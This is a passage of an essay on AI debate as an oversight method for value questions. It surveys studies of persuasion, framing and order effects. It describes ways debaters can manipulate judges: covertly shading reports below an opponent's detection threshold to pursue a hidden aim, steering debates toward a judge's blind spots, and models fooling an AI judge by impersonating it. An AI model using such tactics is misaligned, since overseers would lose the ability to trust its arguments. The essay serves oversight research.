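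A different rule would have debaters state how strong each consideration is. Irving and colleagues suggest something like this for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Each debater states its confidence in every point, and its opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. On a value question, a debater would also have to state a weight, such as how many minutes of saved travel would make up for the unfairness of the charge. The judge could then compare the debater's answers across debates. If it says 6 minutes in this debate but treated the same unfairness as worth 1 minute in a debate about parking fees, it would have to explain the difference. The judge still could not check whether 6 is right. An exact figure can also be overconfident, as in Evans and colleagues' example of someone who has considered all the evidence and says that God is exactly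 72% likely to exist.

The rules could also require debaters to concede sound points. Under the 2018 rules, a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, so it can ignore the others, and the judge cannot tell whether its silence means agreement. Explicit concessions would let the judge stop weighing undisputed points. Carro and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, forbade debaters to concede or abandon their side. Under a concession rule, though, a debater can appear fair by conceding points that do not weaken its case, such as that traffic is a nuisance. The judge could learn more by asking each debater to name its opponent's strongest point and explain why that point does not change its conclusion.

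A rule that debaters must disclose their value premises would catch Alice's claim that "studies show the charge is fair". This rule is the easiest to enforce because nobody needs to know what the debater believes. Bob only has to describe a person who accepts all of Alice's facts and still rejects her conclusion. If such a person could exist, Alice has left out a premise. The rule fails when the debaters and the judge all share the premise so completely that none of them imagines this person. In a debate about immigration, for example, they may all assume without noticing that people not yet born do not count.

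According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a person cannot lie by omitting to make a statement. Rules about conceding and disclosing therefore require more of debaters than not lying.

Finally, a developer could forbid arguments that a debater thinks are bad but expects to persuade the judge. Suppose Alice supports the charge and notices that the judge reveres tradition. She tells the judge that medieval travellers paid tolls at the city gates. The statement is true and Alice believes the conclusion, so she breaks neither the rule against falsehood nor the rule against insincerity. Bob can show that the argument is weak but not that Alice knew it was. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it computes. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover,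 though not necessarily to refute. Bob might see that Alice thinks her own argument is bad, but he would still have to convince a judge who cannot read activations. The rule also would not cover arguments that a debater has come to think are good because they win.

### Choosing a side and the advocate's duty of candour

The 2018 debate rules don't assign sides, so no debater has to lie. Irving and colleagues' reasons include that developers should not explicitly train systems to deceive, and that nobody knows in advance what would count as fooling the judge. The second reason applies especially to value questions.

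*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* went partway towards this in 2024 with a format called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would give if simply asked the question, and its opponent has to defend the other answer. Kenton and colleagues reused their debates with assigned sides, treating the debater whose side matched the model's own answer as the protagonist. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Judges noticed its wrong choices much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they were slightly worse at recognising its right choices. Both debaters were the same model, so the opponent always defended an answer the model had rejected. Kenton and colleagues left the version in which both debaters choose freely for future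 work.

A judge who knows that the protagonist is right 84% of the time has reason to give its choice of side some weight. No such figure exists for value questions, where the choice shows only what training has led the model to prefer or what it expects the judge to like. Carro and colleagues' models often switched sides to suit a judge's described character. If the developer assigns the sides, the judge at least knows that a debater's support for a policy is not evidence for that policy. But a debater that chooses freely can reject both options and propose a better one, such as a congestion charge that pays for cheaper buses.

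Courts do not depend on advocates believing in their case. A lawyer may argue for a client she thinks should lose, but she owes the court a duty of candour. Under Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, she may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the court or offer evidence that she knows is false. If the other side overlooks a binding legal authority directly against her client, she must disclose it. When she appears without an opponent, for example to ask for an emergency order, she must tell the judge every material fact she knows, including those that hurt her case. Another Model Rule forbids her to give her personal opinion at trial on whether her cause is just.

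These duties would suit AI debaters because none of them depends on the debater's moral convictions. A debater could be required to disclose any earlier ruling by the same judge that counts against its side, such as one that a flat parking fee was unfair to low-paid workers. An adviser in a consultancy has no opponent, so it would have the stricter duty to disclose everything material. The comparison with lawyers fails on enforcement, because a court can punish a lawyer years after the case, while a debater is punished only if the judge discovers the breach before she rules. The law also defines which authorities are binding, whereas two debaters may disagree about whether the parking fee is a comparable case.

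### Admitting ignorance

The 2018 rules also let a debater admit ignorance if it can defend doing so. Alice could argue, for instance, that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, which is a stronger claim than saying they are equally good. Bob can test it by adding a free dinner in Bali. If the traveller found the two exactly equal, the dinner should make her choose Bali, so if she still cannot choose, that is evidence for Alice. Bob can then increase the difference. If the traveller would choose Bali once Alaska cost her an extra month's salary, Alice has to narrow her claim to say that nobody can rank the two at similar prices. That narrower claim is more useful to the traveller than just saying the question has no answer.

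Irving and colleagues describe a case where the method works cleanly. Two debaters argue about who would win a board game, in a debate that allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to settle, so they play it. Bob tries to win quickly and Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could answer the question, and if he doesn't, Alice has justified her claim of ignorance.

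A moral argument has no final move that lets Bob win this way. In the immigration debate, Alice can always raise another consideration, or point out that philosophers still disagree about what a state owes to foreigners. A judge who already feels torn may find this convincing. If the judge accepts "no one can know" in 55% of debates, whatever definite answer Bob defends, self-play teaches both debaters to plead ignorance. The trained system would then give that reply to every hard value question, even when one option is clearly worse.

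A developer could test whether debaters claim ignorance too readily by including questions whose answers few people dispute, such as whether an employer should prefer applicants with white-sounding names, and counting how often the debaters say they don't know. The judge could also require Alice to name the considerations she cannot rank and the options she can still rule out. For example, a debater that cannot choose between two visa quotas should still be able to reject a policy of detaining children to frighten their parents.

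### Standards that someone can check

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should at least avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. One test is to compare what other systems say in the same situation. If nearly all of them accurately describe how well a hat protects against ultraviolet light, a system that exaggerates the protection to make a sale has been negligent. The standard does not depend on the system's motives or beliefs. Evans and colleagues prefer it to an honesty standard partly because a company could evade an honesty check by building a system too opaque for anyone to work out what it believed.

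On controversial questions, they would penalise overconfidence. A system could not flatly state that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could say so while acknowledging that many people read the evidence differently. Under this rule, a debater could defend almost any moral view as long as it did not present the view as settled. The judge could still require its factual premises to be true, along with claims such as "nearly everyone thinks the charge is unfair", which a survey can test.

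Hedging is always safer under such a rule, so systems might hedge everything, and debaters might always plead ignorance. Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant hedging irritating and to prefer systems that avoid it. In a debate, the judge would have to discourage it herself by marking down empty caveats.

They also suggest asking a system follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change her mind after a day of independent research. This suits value questions because the reply is a prediction about the user, which can be wrong even if there are no moral facts. In a debate, a developer could give a sample of judges a day to do that research and penalise debaters whose predictions about them were wrong.

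Comparing a debater's claims with those of other systems helps less when the claims are moral, because agreement among systems is then only weak evidence. Someone would also have to decide which moral views count as settled. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture whoever evaluates truthfulness and use that role for censorship, and a body that ruled on values would be an even more attractive target. It would be safer to limit the honesty standard to a debater's facts, its stated confidence and its predictions about the judge.

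Even then, the standard would not cover misleading but true statements, and it would nearly always let a system stay silent. A debater could accurately describe every family that an immigration policy would separate and never mention the families it would reunite.

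## How debaters can exploit or change a judge's values

A debater can win a debate about values without saying anything false. It can tell the judge what she already believes, or restate its case in her moral or political terms. It can select true evidence that gives her a slanted picture. It can also change what she cares about during the debate, so that she ends up judging by different standards.

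### Telling the judge what she already believes

In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured belief bias by asking people whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be a cigarette. When the conclusion was believable, people accepted 89% of valid arguments and 71% of invalid ones, a gap of 18 points. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 56% and 10%, a gap of 46 points. People seem to have checked arguments much more carefully when they disbelieved the conclusion.

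A debater that defends the judge's existing view can win with weaker arguments than its opponent needs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a test on AI judges prompted with a true or false belief about a technology, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% among judges with a true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% among judges with a false one. The debaters did not know what the judges believed, so flattery cannot explain the shift. Obedience may explain part of it, because the prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint. Other models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. Among human judges, debate corrected mistaken beliefs far more often than it reversed correct ones. But the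 experimenters chose topics on which people hold weak opinions, and opinions on immigration are usually stronger.

### Arguing in the judge's own terms

Besides agreeing with the judge, a debater that knows her outlook can use moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from values the listener holds, even if the position's usual supporters argue from different ones. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, found that people rarely do this unprompted. They asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty. In later experiments, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more after reading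 an argument that the armed forces help disadvantaged people escape poverty.

Training a model to win debates would reward the skill that Feinberg and Willer's volunteers lacked, which is arguing from the other side's values. Some models already choose their side to suit the judge. It is not obvious that anyone should prevent this. For a patriotic judge, the patriotism of gay couples is a real reason to support same-sex marriage, and a good teacher also starts from what a student cares about.

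Most people hold values that can conflict. If a judge cares about both fairness and freedom, Alice can present the congestion charge as fair to bus passengers, while Bob can present it as a limit on the freedom to drive. If the judge's verdict depends on which debater appeals to her values more skilfully, it is poor evidence of how she weighs fairness against freedom. Reframing does the least harm when both debaters do it, because the judge then hears reasons she cares about on each side.

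### Slanted evidence and changed values

Suppose an immigration policy affects 100 families, reuniting 70 and separating 30. Alice describes ten of the separated families in detail, and the judge comes to think the policy mostly separates families. Bob can correct this factual mistake by giving the totals.

Often there is no total to compare a debater's selection with. Alice might spend most of her words on what migrants hope for and few on the cost of housing. Whether her selection is slanted depends on how much space each subject deserves, and that depends on how much each one matters, which is the question being debated. When a question has a checkable answer, a developer can penalise slanted evidence indirectly by denying debaters credit for wins where the judge reached a wrong answer. Without a checkable answer, a debater earns the same reward for winning with slanted evidence as with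 good evidence.

A change in the judge's values is even harder to penalise. If she ends the debate caring more about migrants, she may have noticed something she had overlooked, or Alice may have worn her down. Either way, she gives a new verdict and feels sure of it. Asking her again a year later would not show which happened, because she would answer with the values the debate had changed. A developer could record her values beforehand and penalise any debater who shifts them, but that would also penalise a debater who persuaded a slaveholder that slavery was wrong.

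Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) proposes that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. This definition works well for beliefs, since most people agree that beliefs should fit the evidence, but it helps less with values, because debaters may disagree about which desires are ideal. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which avoids the question of ideals and suggests a test.

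A developer could check whether a change in the judge's values lasts after she learns how a debater influenced her. Suppose Alice shows the judge a photograph of a crying child, and the judge starts to give more weight to family separation. Bob then tells her that Alice chose the picture from 400 others because it had moved similar judges the most. If the judge still gives family separation more weight, the photograph may have reminded her of something she cares about. If she returns to her earlier view, the photograph's effect depended on her not knowing how it was chosen.

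Another test is to use the same technique for the opposite side. If vivid photographs move judges as far towards a strict policy as towards a generous one, the shift is not evidence for either policy. This test doesn't require a known correct answer, but it provides little evidence about any particular argument, because both sides may have good arguments.

A third test could adapt the design of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which held debates about one aspect of a technology and then asked some judges about a different aspect. The paper reports that the benefit carried over, but accuracy rose only from 51% to 58%, which was not distinguishable from chance. To test for changes in values, a developer could ask the judge about prison sentences before and after a debate on a congestion charge. If her view of prisons has changed, the debate has altered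 something more general than her opinion about traffic. The change may still be good, but it deserves a closer look.

### A second aim behind a winning argument

Winning may not be all that a debater is trying to do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the September 2026 paper by Holland and colleagues, gives a debater two objectives. Its task objective is to win. Its latent objective is some other effect it wants the exchange to have. The debater maximises

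U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is its probability of winning, Ψ measures how far it achieves its other aim, and λ is how much it cares about that aim. Many strategies may win often enough to satisfy the developer. Among those, the debater is free to choose the one that serves its latent objective best.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is by using evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the correct verdict from true statements, but also forms a view about who is to blame. In a debate about a congestion charge, Alice could likewise support the charge with examples that all make one political party look bad.

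Holland and colleagues prove their result for the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice states a probability at each step and Bob may object. They measure how much the transcript reveals about a hidden hypothesis, Q, which is either +1 or −1. Alice estimates each probability honestly and then adds Δ × Q, which shifts every report slightly up or down. An honest Bob has no grounds to object if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K and K is the sensitivity of the plan. Alice's chance of winning then changes by at most about one and a half percentage points.

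The information Alice's shading reveals over the debate grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the hypothesis is largely disclosed. When K is 1, she can shade each report by up to 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. The paper's discussion gives a faster rate, ΔT, at which 2,400 steps would be enough, but the theorem proves only the slower rate.

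A leak that needs millions of steps is not alarming in itself, but a debater arguing in words can use much cruder methods. If Alice has to name one family that a policy wrongs, any such family will do, so she can always choose one from the country whose migrants she wants the judge to pity. The theorem is also only about what the transcript reveals, whether or not the judge notices it. Holland and colleagues mention a version where the debater tries to distort the judge's beliefs, but their proofs do not cover it.

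As a partial remedy, Bob can object to drift as well as to single errors. The judge averages the differences between Alice's last N reports and the judge's own answers to the same questions. Random errors tend to cancel in this average, but a consistent bias does not. Alice loses the challenge if the average difference is at least 1/(4d√N). An honest Alice who is right still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one who shades every report by 1/(d√N) or more wins with probability at most 1/150.

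The check's window must cover 256 steps for its guarantee to extend to shading as small as 1/(16d), the level below which Alice was safe before. If the judge samples each step as many times as she would a single disputed step, she needs about 5 billion answers when K is 1. Even then, Alice can shade by less than the threshold, or shade up on some steps and down on others so that the average is zero. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

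The check has a further weakness on value questions because it compares Alice's reports with the judge's own answers. It can catch Alice misreporting what the judge thinks, but not choosing which true statements to make. If Alice has already changed the judge's values, the judge's answers will have changed too, and the comparison will show no difference.

### What one AI speaker achieves

Experiments with a single AI speaker give some idea of how far a debater could move a judge. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent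 who did not have them. Without them, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person. The experimenters assigned sides at random, so the model's success could not have come from defending better positions. They measured opinions only immediately before and after the debate.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 models could persuade about 77,000 people in the United Kingdom on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and a better prompt increased it by up to 27%, while tailoring the message to the listener added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained.

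The two studies differ on how much personal details help with persuasion. The larger study's estimate is more precise, but it may understate what a debater could learn in training, because a debater that faces the same judge thousands of times learns far more about her than her age and politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to reduce their accuracy. This is somewhat encouraging for debate, because an opponent can refute a false statistic. Refutation would not help against a model that learned to be as persuasive with true statistics.

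Another paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations show an effect on what people do as well as on what they tell a survey. None of these studies had a second AI system argue the other side to the same listener. Two equally persuasive debaters might cancel out each other's effect on the verdict and still change what the judge cares about, for example if both kept appealing to her fear of crime.

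### Steering towards the judge's errors

Persuasive debaters would be less of a problem if they could not predict the judge's mistakes. If a judge misreads one argument in twenty at random, neither debater can exploit her errors, and repeating the debate would average them out. But a debater can learn to take advantage of a judge who always misreads the same kind of argument.

Voudouris (2026) argues in a seminar talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that debaters can therefore exploit debate by steering the argument towards a judge's blind spots. Elsewhere, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and two co-authors call this problem judge hacking. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a March meeting, summarises his finding as showing that debate can backfire. His analysis is theoretical, so it shows that the danger exists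 but not how often trained debaters would cause it.

UK AISI's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a judge who is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of the questions people normally ask her. Even if ε is only 1%, well-trained debaters may bring her almost nothing but questions from that 1%, because debaters choose which question finally reaches her. Her accuracy on everyday questions would then be a poor guide to her accuracy in debates.

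The proposed remedy lets Bob rewrite the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. Alice can win only if her argument survives whatever he changes, so a verdict in her favour cannot rest on a few mistakes. A commenter pointed out that nobody can measure ε on questions that have no independent answer, and that all the answers bearing on one question may fit within ε, which would let Bob rewrite them all. For example, the judgments relevant to a single immigration policy are a tiny part of everything a judge might be asked, so Alice might lose however good her case was.

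The reply in the post's comments is that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give better answers to compare with, and that developers could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. Comparing with such teams' answers could work for value questions if one accepts longer reflection as the standard. Adjusting ε this way shows only how cautious the developer can be while keeping the system useful.

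### The amplifier model

Whether a debater succeeds in steering a judge depends on how the judge responds when someone points out her error. Irving and Askell's amplifier model in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is based on this idea. In the model, debate improves judges who correct their biases and makes other judges worse.

Invented numbers show why a threshold might separate the two cases. Suppose Alice wins 50% of debates without appealing to the judge's bias and 70% if she appeals to it and Bob says nothing. If Bob exposes the appeal and the judge corrects herself, Alice wins only 20%. If the judge resents the accusation, Alice wins 80%. Let q be the probability that the judge corrects herself. Alice's chance of winning after an exposed appeal is

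0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

This is above 50% whenever q is below 0.5. A judge with q = 0.45 is very similar to one with q = 0.55, but trained debaters would appeal to the first judge's bias in every debate and never to the second's.

At q = 0.4, Bob should still expose the appeal, because doing so cuts Alice's chance of winning from 70% to 56%. But she would have only a 50% chance if she argued fairly, so she keeps making the appeal. Manipulation can therefore improve a debater's chances even when the opponent has good reason to expose it and does so every time.

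Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition". They note that the region between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fail on many of them. Thresholds seem likely to vary this much on questions of value. A judge may correct herself at once when Bob points out that she treated an applicant differently because of his name, but take offence when he suggests that national loyalty is distorting her view of migrants. She may be right to take offence if that loyalty is one of her values and not a bias.

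### Whether an opponent can expose manipulation

The main defence of debate is that the opponent is as capable as the manipulator and gains by exposing it. Some evidence from training supports this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned from an AI judge's verdicts on problems with checkable answers. A model that argued alone learned to fool the judge, for example by impersonating it or adding remarks such as "The judge is convinced". In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind report that adding an opponent reduced the fooling. Letting the first debater reply to the opponent also made up for much of the disadvantage of using a weaker judge. However, the opponent itself easily swayed the weaker judge.

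An opponent's warning about manipulation helps only if the judge checks it. In the coding and logic tasks of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate improved verdicts when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Other judges treated them as testimony and checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken. On a value question, the judge may have nothing to run or look up, and so may have only the debaters' word. An accusation such as "My opponent is exploiting your patriotism" is also effective against an honest opponent. If judges dislike feeling manipulated, debaters will learn to make the accusation whether or not it is true.

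People often fail to notice manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. In most of the debates, one side tried to manipulate the judge by returning repeatedly to an early claim, committing logical fallacies, using needless jargon or writing more. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of judges could identify the manipulative side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, which suggests that a warning from an opponent might have helped.

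The experiment did not include such a warning. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the opponent never replied to the manipulation. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to the effect of unanswered rhetoric than to the effect it would have against a capable opponent. Liu and colleagues also kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which makes the effect larger than that of rhetoric picked at random, though a trained debater would also keep what works. If the question had been about values, nobody could have said which of the changed verdicts were mistakes.

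A warning can also come too late. If Alice has already led the judge to care much more about order than about kindness, the judge may reasonably answer Bob's complaint by saying she is glad to have realized that order matters more. Bob would have to object before the judge's values change, but early in the debate he may not know that the change is coming.

The defence is weakest when both debaters gain from the same bias. Suppose the immigration judge gives migrants less weight than she would after reflection, and the two policies before her are about equally bad for them. If both debaters argue only from citizens' interests, each wins half the time. If Bob tells her she is neglecting migrants, he annoys her without helping his own policy, and his chance of winning drops to, say, 45%, so he stays silent, and so does Alice. Under a zero-sum reward, a debater exposes a bias only when it hurts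 their own side more than the other. A third policy that is much better for migrants might never come up, even though both debaters know about it.

A developer could train a third model to find considerations that both debaters left out. It would read the finished debate, add one such consideration, and earn a reward if that changed a new judge's verdict. This would work if the new judge cared about migrants once someone mentioned them. If she shared the first judge's bias, the third model would learn, as the debaters had, to leave the migrants out.

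## How the order and wording of arguments affect the verdict

Even honest debaters who leave nothing out must choose the order of their arguments and the words they use to describe the options. If either choice changes the verdict, training will teach debaters to make that choice in their own favour.

### A toy model of path dependence

On a question of fact, an ideal judge reaches the same conclusion whatever order she hears the evidence in. Suppose she follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Her odds that a claim is true become

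final odds = starting odds × (strength of A) × (strength of B, given A)

where an argument's strength is the factor by which it multiplies the odds. If she hears B first, the two factors may change but their product does not. For example, B may add little after A because both rely on the same traffic count, but then A adds correspondingly little after B.

Now suppose the immigration judge starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. Alice supports the more open policy and argues that where people are born is luck, which should not decide how well they live. Bob replies that a country is like a family, whose members owe each other more than they owe strangers. Heard alone, Alice's argument would multiply the odds in favour of the open policy by 4, and Bob's would divide them by 4. But each argument disarms the other. Once the judge has accepted Alice's point about luck, the family comparison sounds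 like an excuse for inherited privilege. Once she has accepted the family comparison, Alice seems to be asking a mother to treat all the world's children alike. Whichever argument comes second has a strength of 1, so it changes nothing:

Alice first: 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, or an 80% chance that she favours the open policy

Bob first: 1 × ¼ × 1 = ¼, or a 20% chance

Whichever view the judge reaches, repeating the arguments does not change her mind. The first speaker determines which view she reaches. Self-play would therefore teach debaters to open with whatever most weakens the other side's case, which may not be their best argument.

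A judge who followed Bayes' rule could not do this, because the two products would have to be equal. People do it with factual questions too, but there evidence can correct them. If the debate were about the policy's effect on rents, one debater might produce a statistic that divided the judge's odds by 100, whatever probability she had reached. Her probability would fall to about 4% on one path and 0.25% on the other, so she would give the same answer. Value questions have no such statistic, but a firm conviction can sometimes have the same effect. A judge who is certain that a state must not detain children to frighten their parents will probably reject that policy whoever speaks first. Order matters most on questions where she has no conviction that strong, which are also the ones where she most needs help.

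Real judges may also err in the opposite direction by siding with whoever spoke last, as the AI judge tended to do in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. The second speaker would then choose the end point.

### Order effects among philosophers

Much of the evidence on order comes from two trolley cases that Singer compared, diverting the trolley (Switch) and pushing the man off the footbridge (Push). According to Demaree-Cotton's 2016 review, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) reported that earlier cases could change people's answers to Switch, but only if those cases were similar to it. She also reviews a study by Lanteri and colleagues in which 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they considered Switch first, and 78% when they considered Push first. Their opinions of pushing hardly changed (46% and 48%).

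Thinking about pushing the man off the footbridge made diverting the trolley look worse, but thinking about diverting the trolley did not make pushing him look better. A debater arguing against diverting would therefore gain by bringing up the footbridge case early, and its opponent would have no equally effective opening.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. The study used trolley cases, cases comparing harmful acts with harmful omissions, and cases of moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody.

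Order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog post about the same research, describes a question asked after the cases about whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine of the double effect holds that it is. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% agreed with the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of two pairs of cases favoured the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel's explanation is that people who see Push first tend to rate both acts as equally bad, so they don't need a principle that distinguishes them. The philosophers seemed to be choosing principles to justify judgments that the order had already influenced.

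If that happens in a debate, the opening case could affect every later step, because the judge would apply her new principle to all of them. The evidence for it is mixed. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a 2015 follow-up by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time the order made no real difference to the philosophers, 59% of whom accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or a similar case first. But the new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison.

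The effect on the cases themselves did reappear. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated diverting the trolley (the Switch case) 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says later studies have confirmed that experts are as susceptible as other people.

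### Saving 200 or losing 400

The classic experiment on wording is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

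The psychologist David Mandel suggests that these choices may be reasonable, because people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their own version of the experiment, in which 79% of philosophers took the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. When participants then considered a similar disaster described in the opposite terms, their choices moved closer to an even split. On Mandel's account, the second description should have had its usual effect, since its wording was the same whether people read it first or second.

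This matters for debate because an opponent can always restate the options. If Alice says that a policy will reunite 70 families out of 100, Bob can say that 30 will stay apart. The move towards an even split might mean that seeing both descriptions weakens the effect of wording. It might also mean that some people stuck to their first answer, so the first description still influenced them. Bob would tell the judge that the descriptions are equivalent, but nobody told the participants, so the experiment may understate what an opponent can do.

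*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same options. When different people saw each description, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 39% and 61% saying yes to a question that divides people evenly. The published experiments probably exaggerate the effect, since journals prefer striking results and a suspicious number of the studies only just reached statistical significance. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 45% and 55%.

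About 85% of the results came from the disease problem or variations on it. The average is therefore a good guide to how people choose between a certain and a risky rescue, but a weaker one to arguments about fairness or immigration. In the few scenarios where no lives were at risk, the effect was 0.43 before any correction, not significantly smaller than in the others.

### How many verdicts would change

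Demaree-Cotton thinks philosophers have made too much of these findings, because an effect can be real without changing most people's minds. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read the stranger version first, 88% judged the lie to a friend to be worse, compared with 66% when they read the friend version first. The difference is 22 points, so she infers that about 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across the significant effects in her review, this share averaged 80%. She suggests that this is reliable enough to give people some initial justification for trusting their moral judgments. She also expects judgments about everyday cases to be more stable than answers to strange dilemmas, because people hold firmer views about everyday cases.

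McDonald and colleagues object to the calculation because a difference between two groups shows only the net change. If changing the order would switch 30 people in 100 from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, the groups would differ by 20 points, although 40 people would have changed their answers. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the largest share of people whose answers could have stayed the same, and the true figure may be lower. Finding it requires testing the same people under both conditions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of moral judgments.

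Even if Demaree-Cotton's 80% is right for people in general, it is not very reassuring for AI debate. A person who meets moral questions in no particular order may reasonably ignore an effect that changes one judgment in five, but a debater would look for that effect on every question. If the order alone moves 20 judges in 100, a debater can raise its share of verdicts from 40% to 60% without improving its argument. It can also use several effects at once. If each of four had an independent 20% chance of deciding the verdict, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Demaree-Cotton says such effects could add up but that, as far as she knew, nobody had tested whether they do.

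### Evidence about long reflection

The judge's considered view is supposed to be better than a quick survey answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of their participants to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, against 49 seconds for the others, but the order effects were just as large. However, the study tested only about a minute and a half of thought, while the ideal of reflection calls for months.

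The philosophers' careers provide some indirect evidence about longer periods. In the 2015 study, 77% of them already knew the trolley cases and the doctrine of the double effect, and 40% reported a stable opinion about them. Neither familiarity nor a stable opinion reduced the order effects. But people can know a famous puzzle for decades without thinking hard about it, and an opinion may be less stable than its owner believes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the result and still suspected that the leading writers on the trolley problem would give the same answers in either order.

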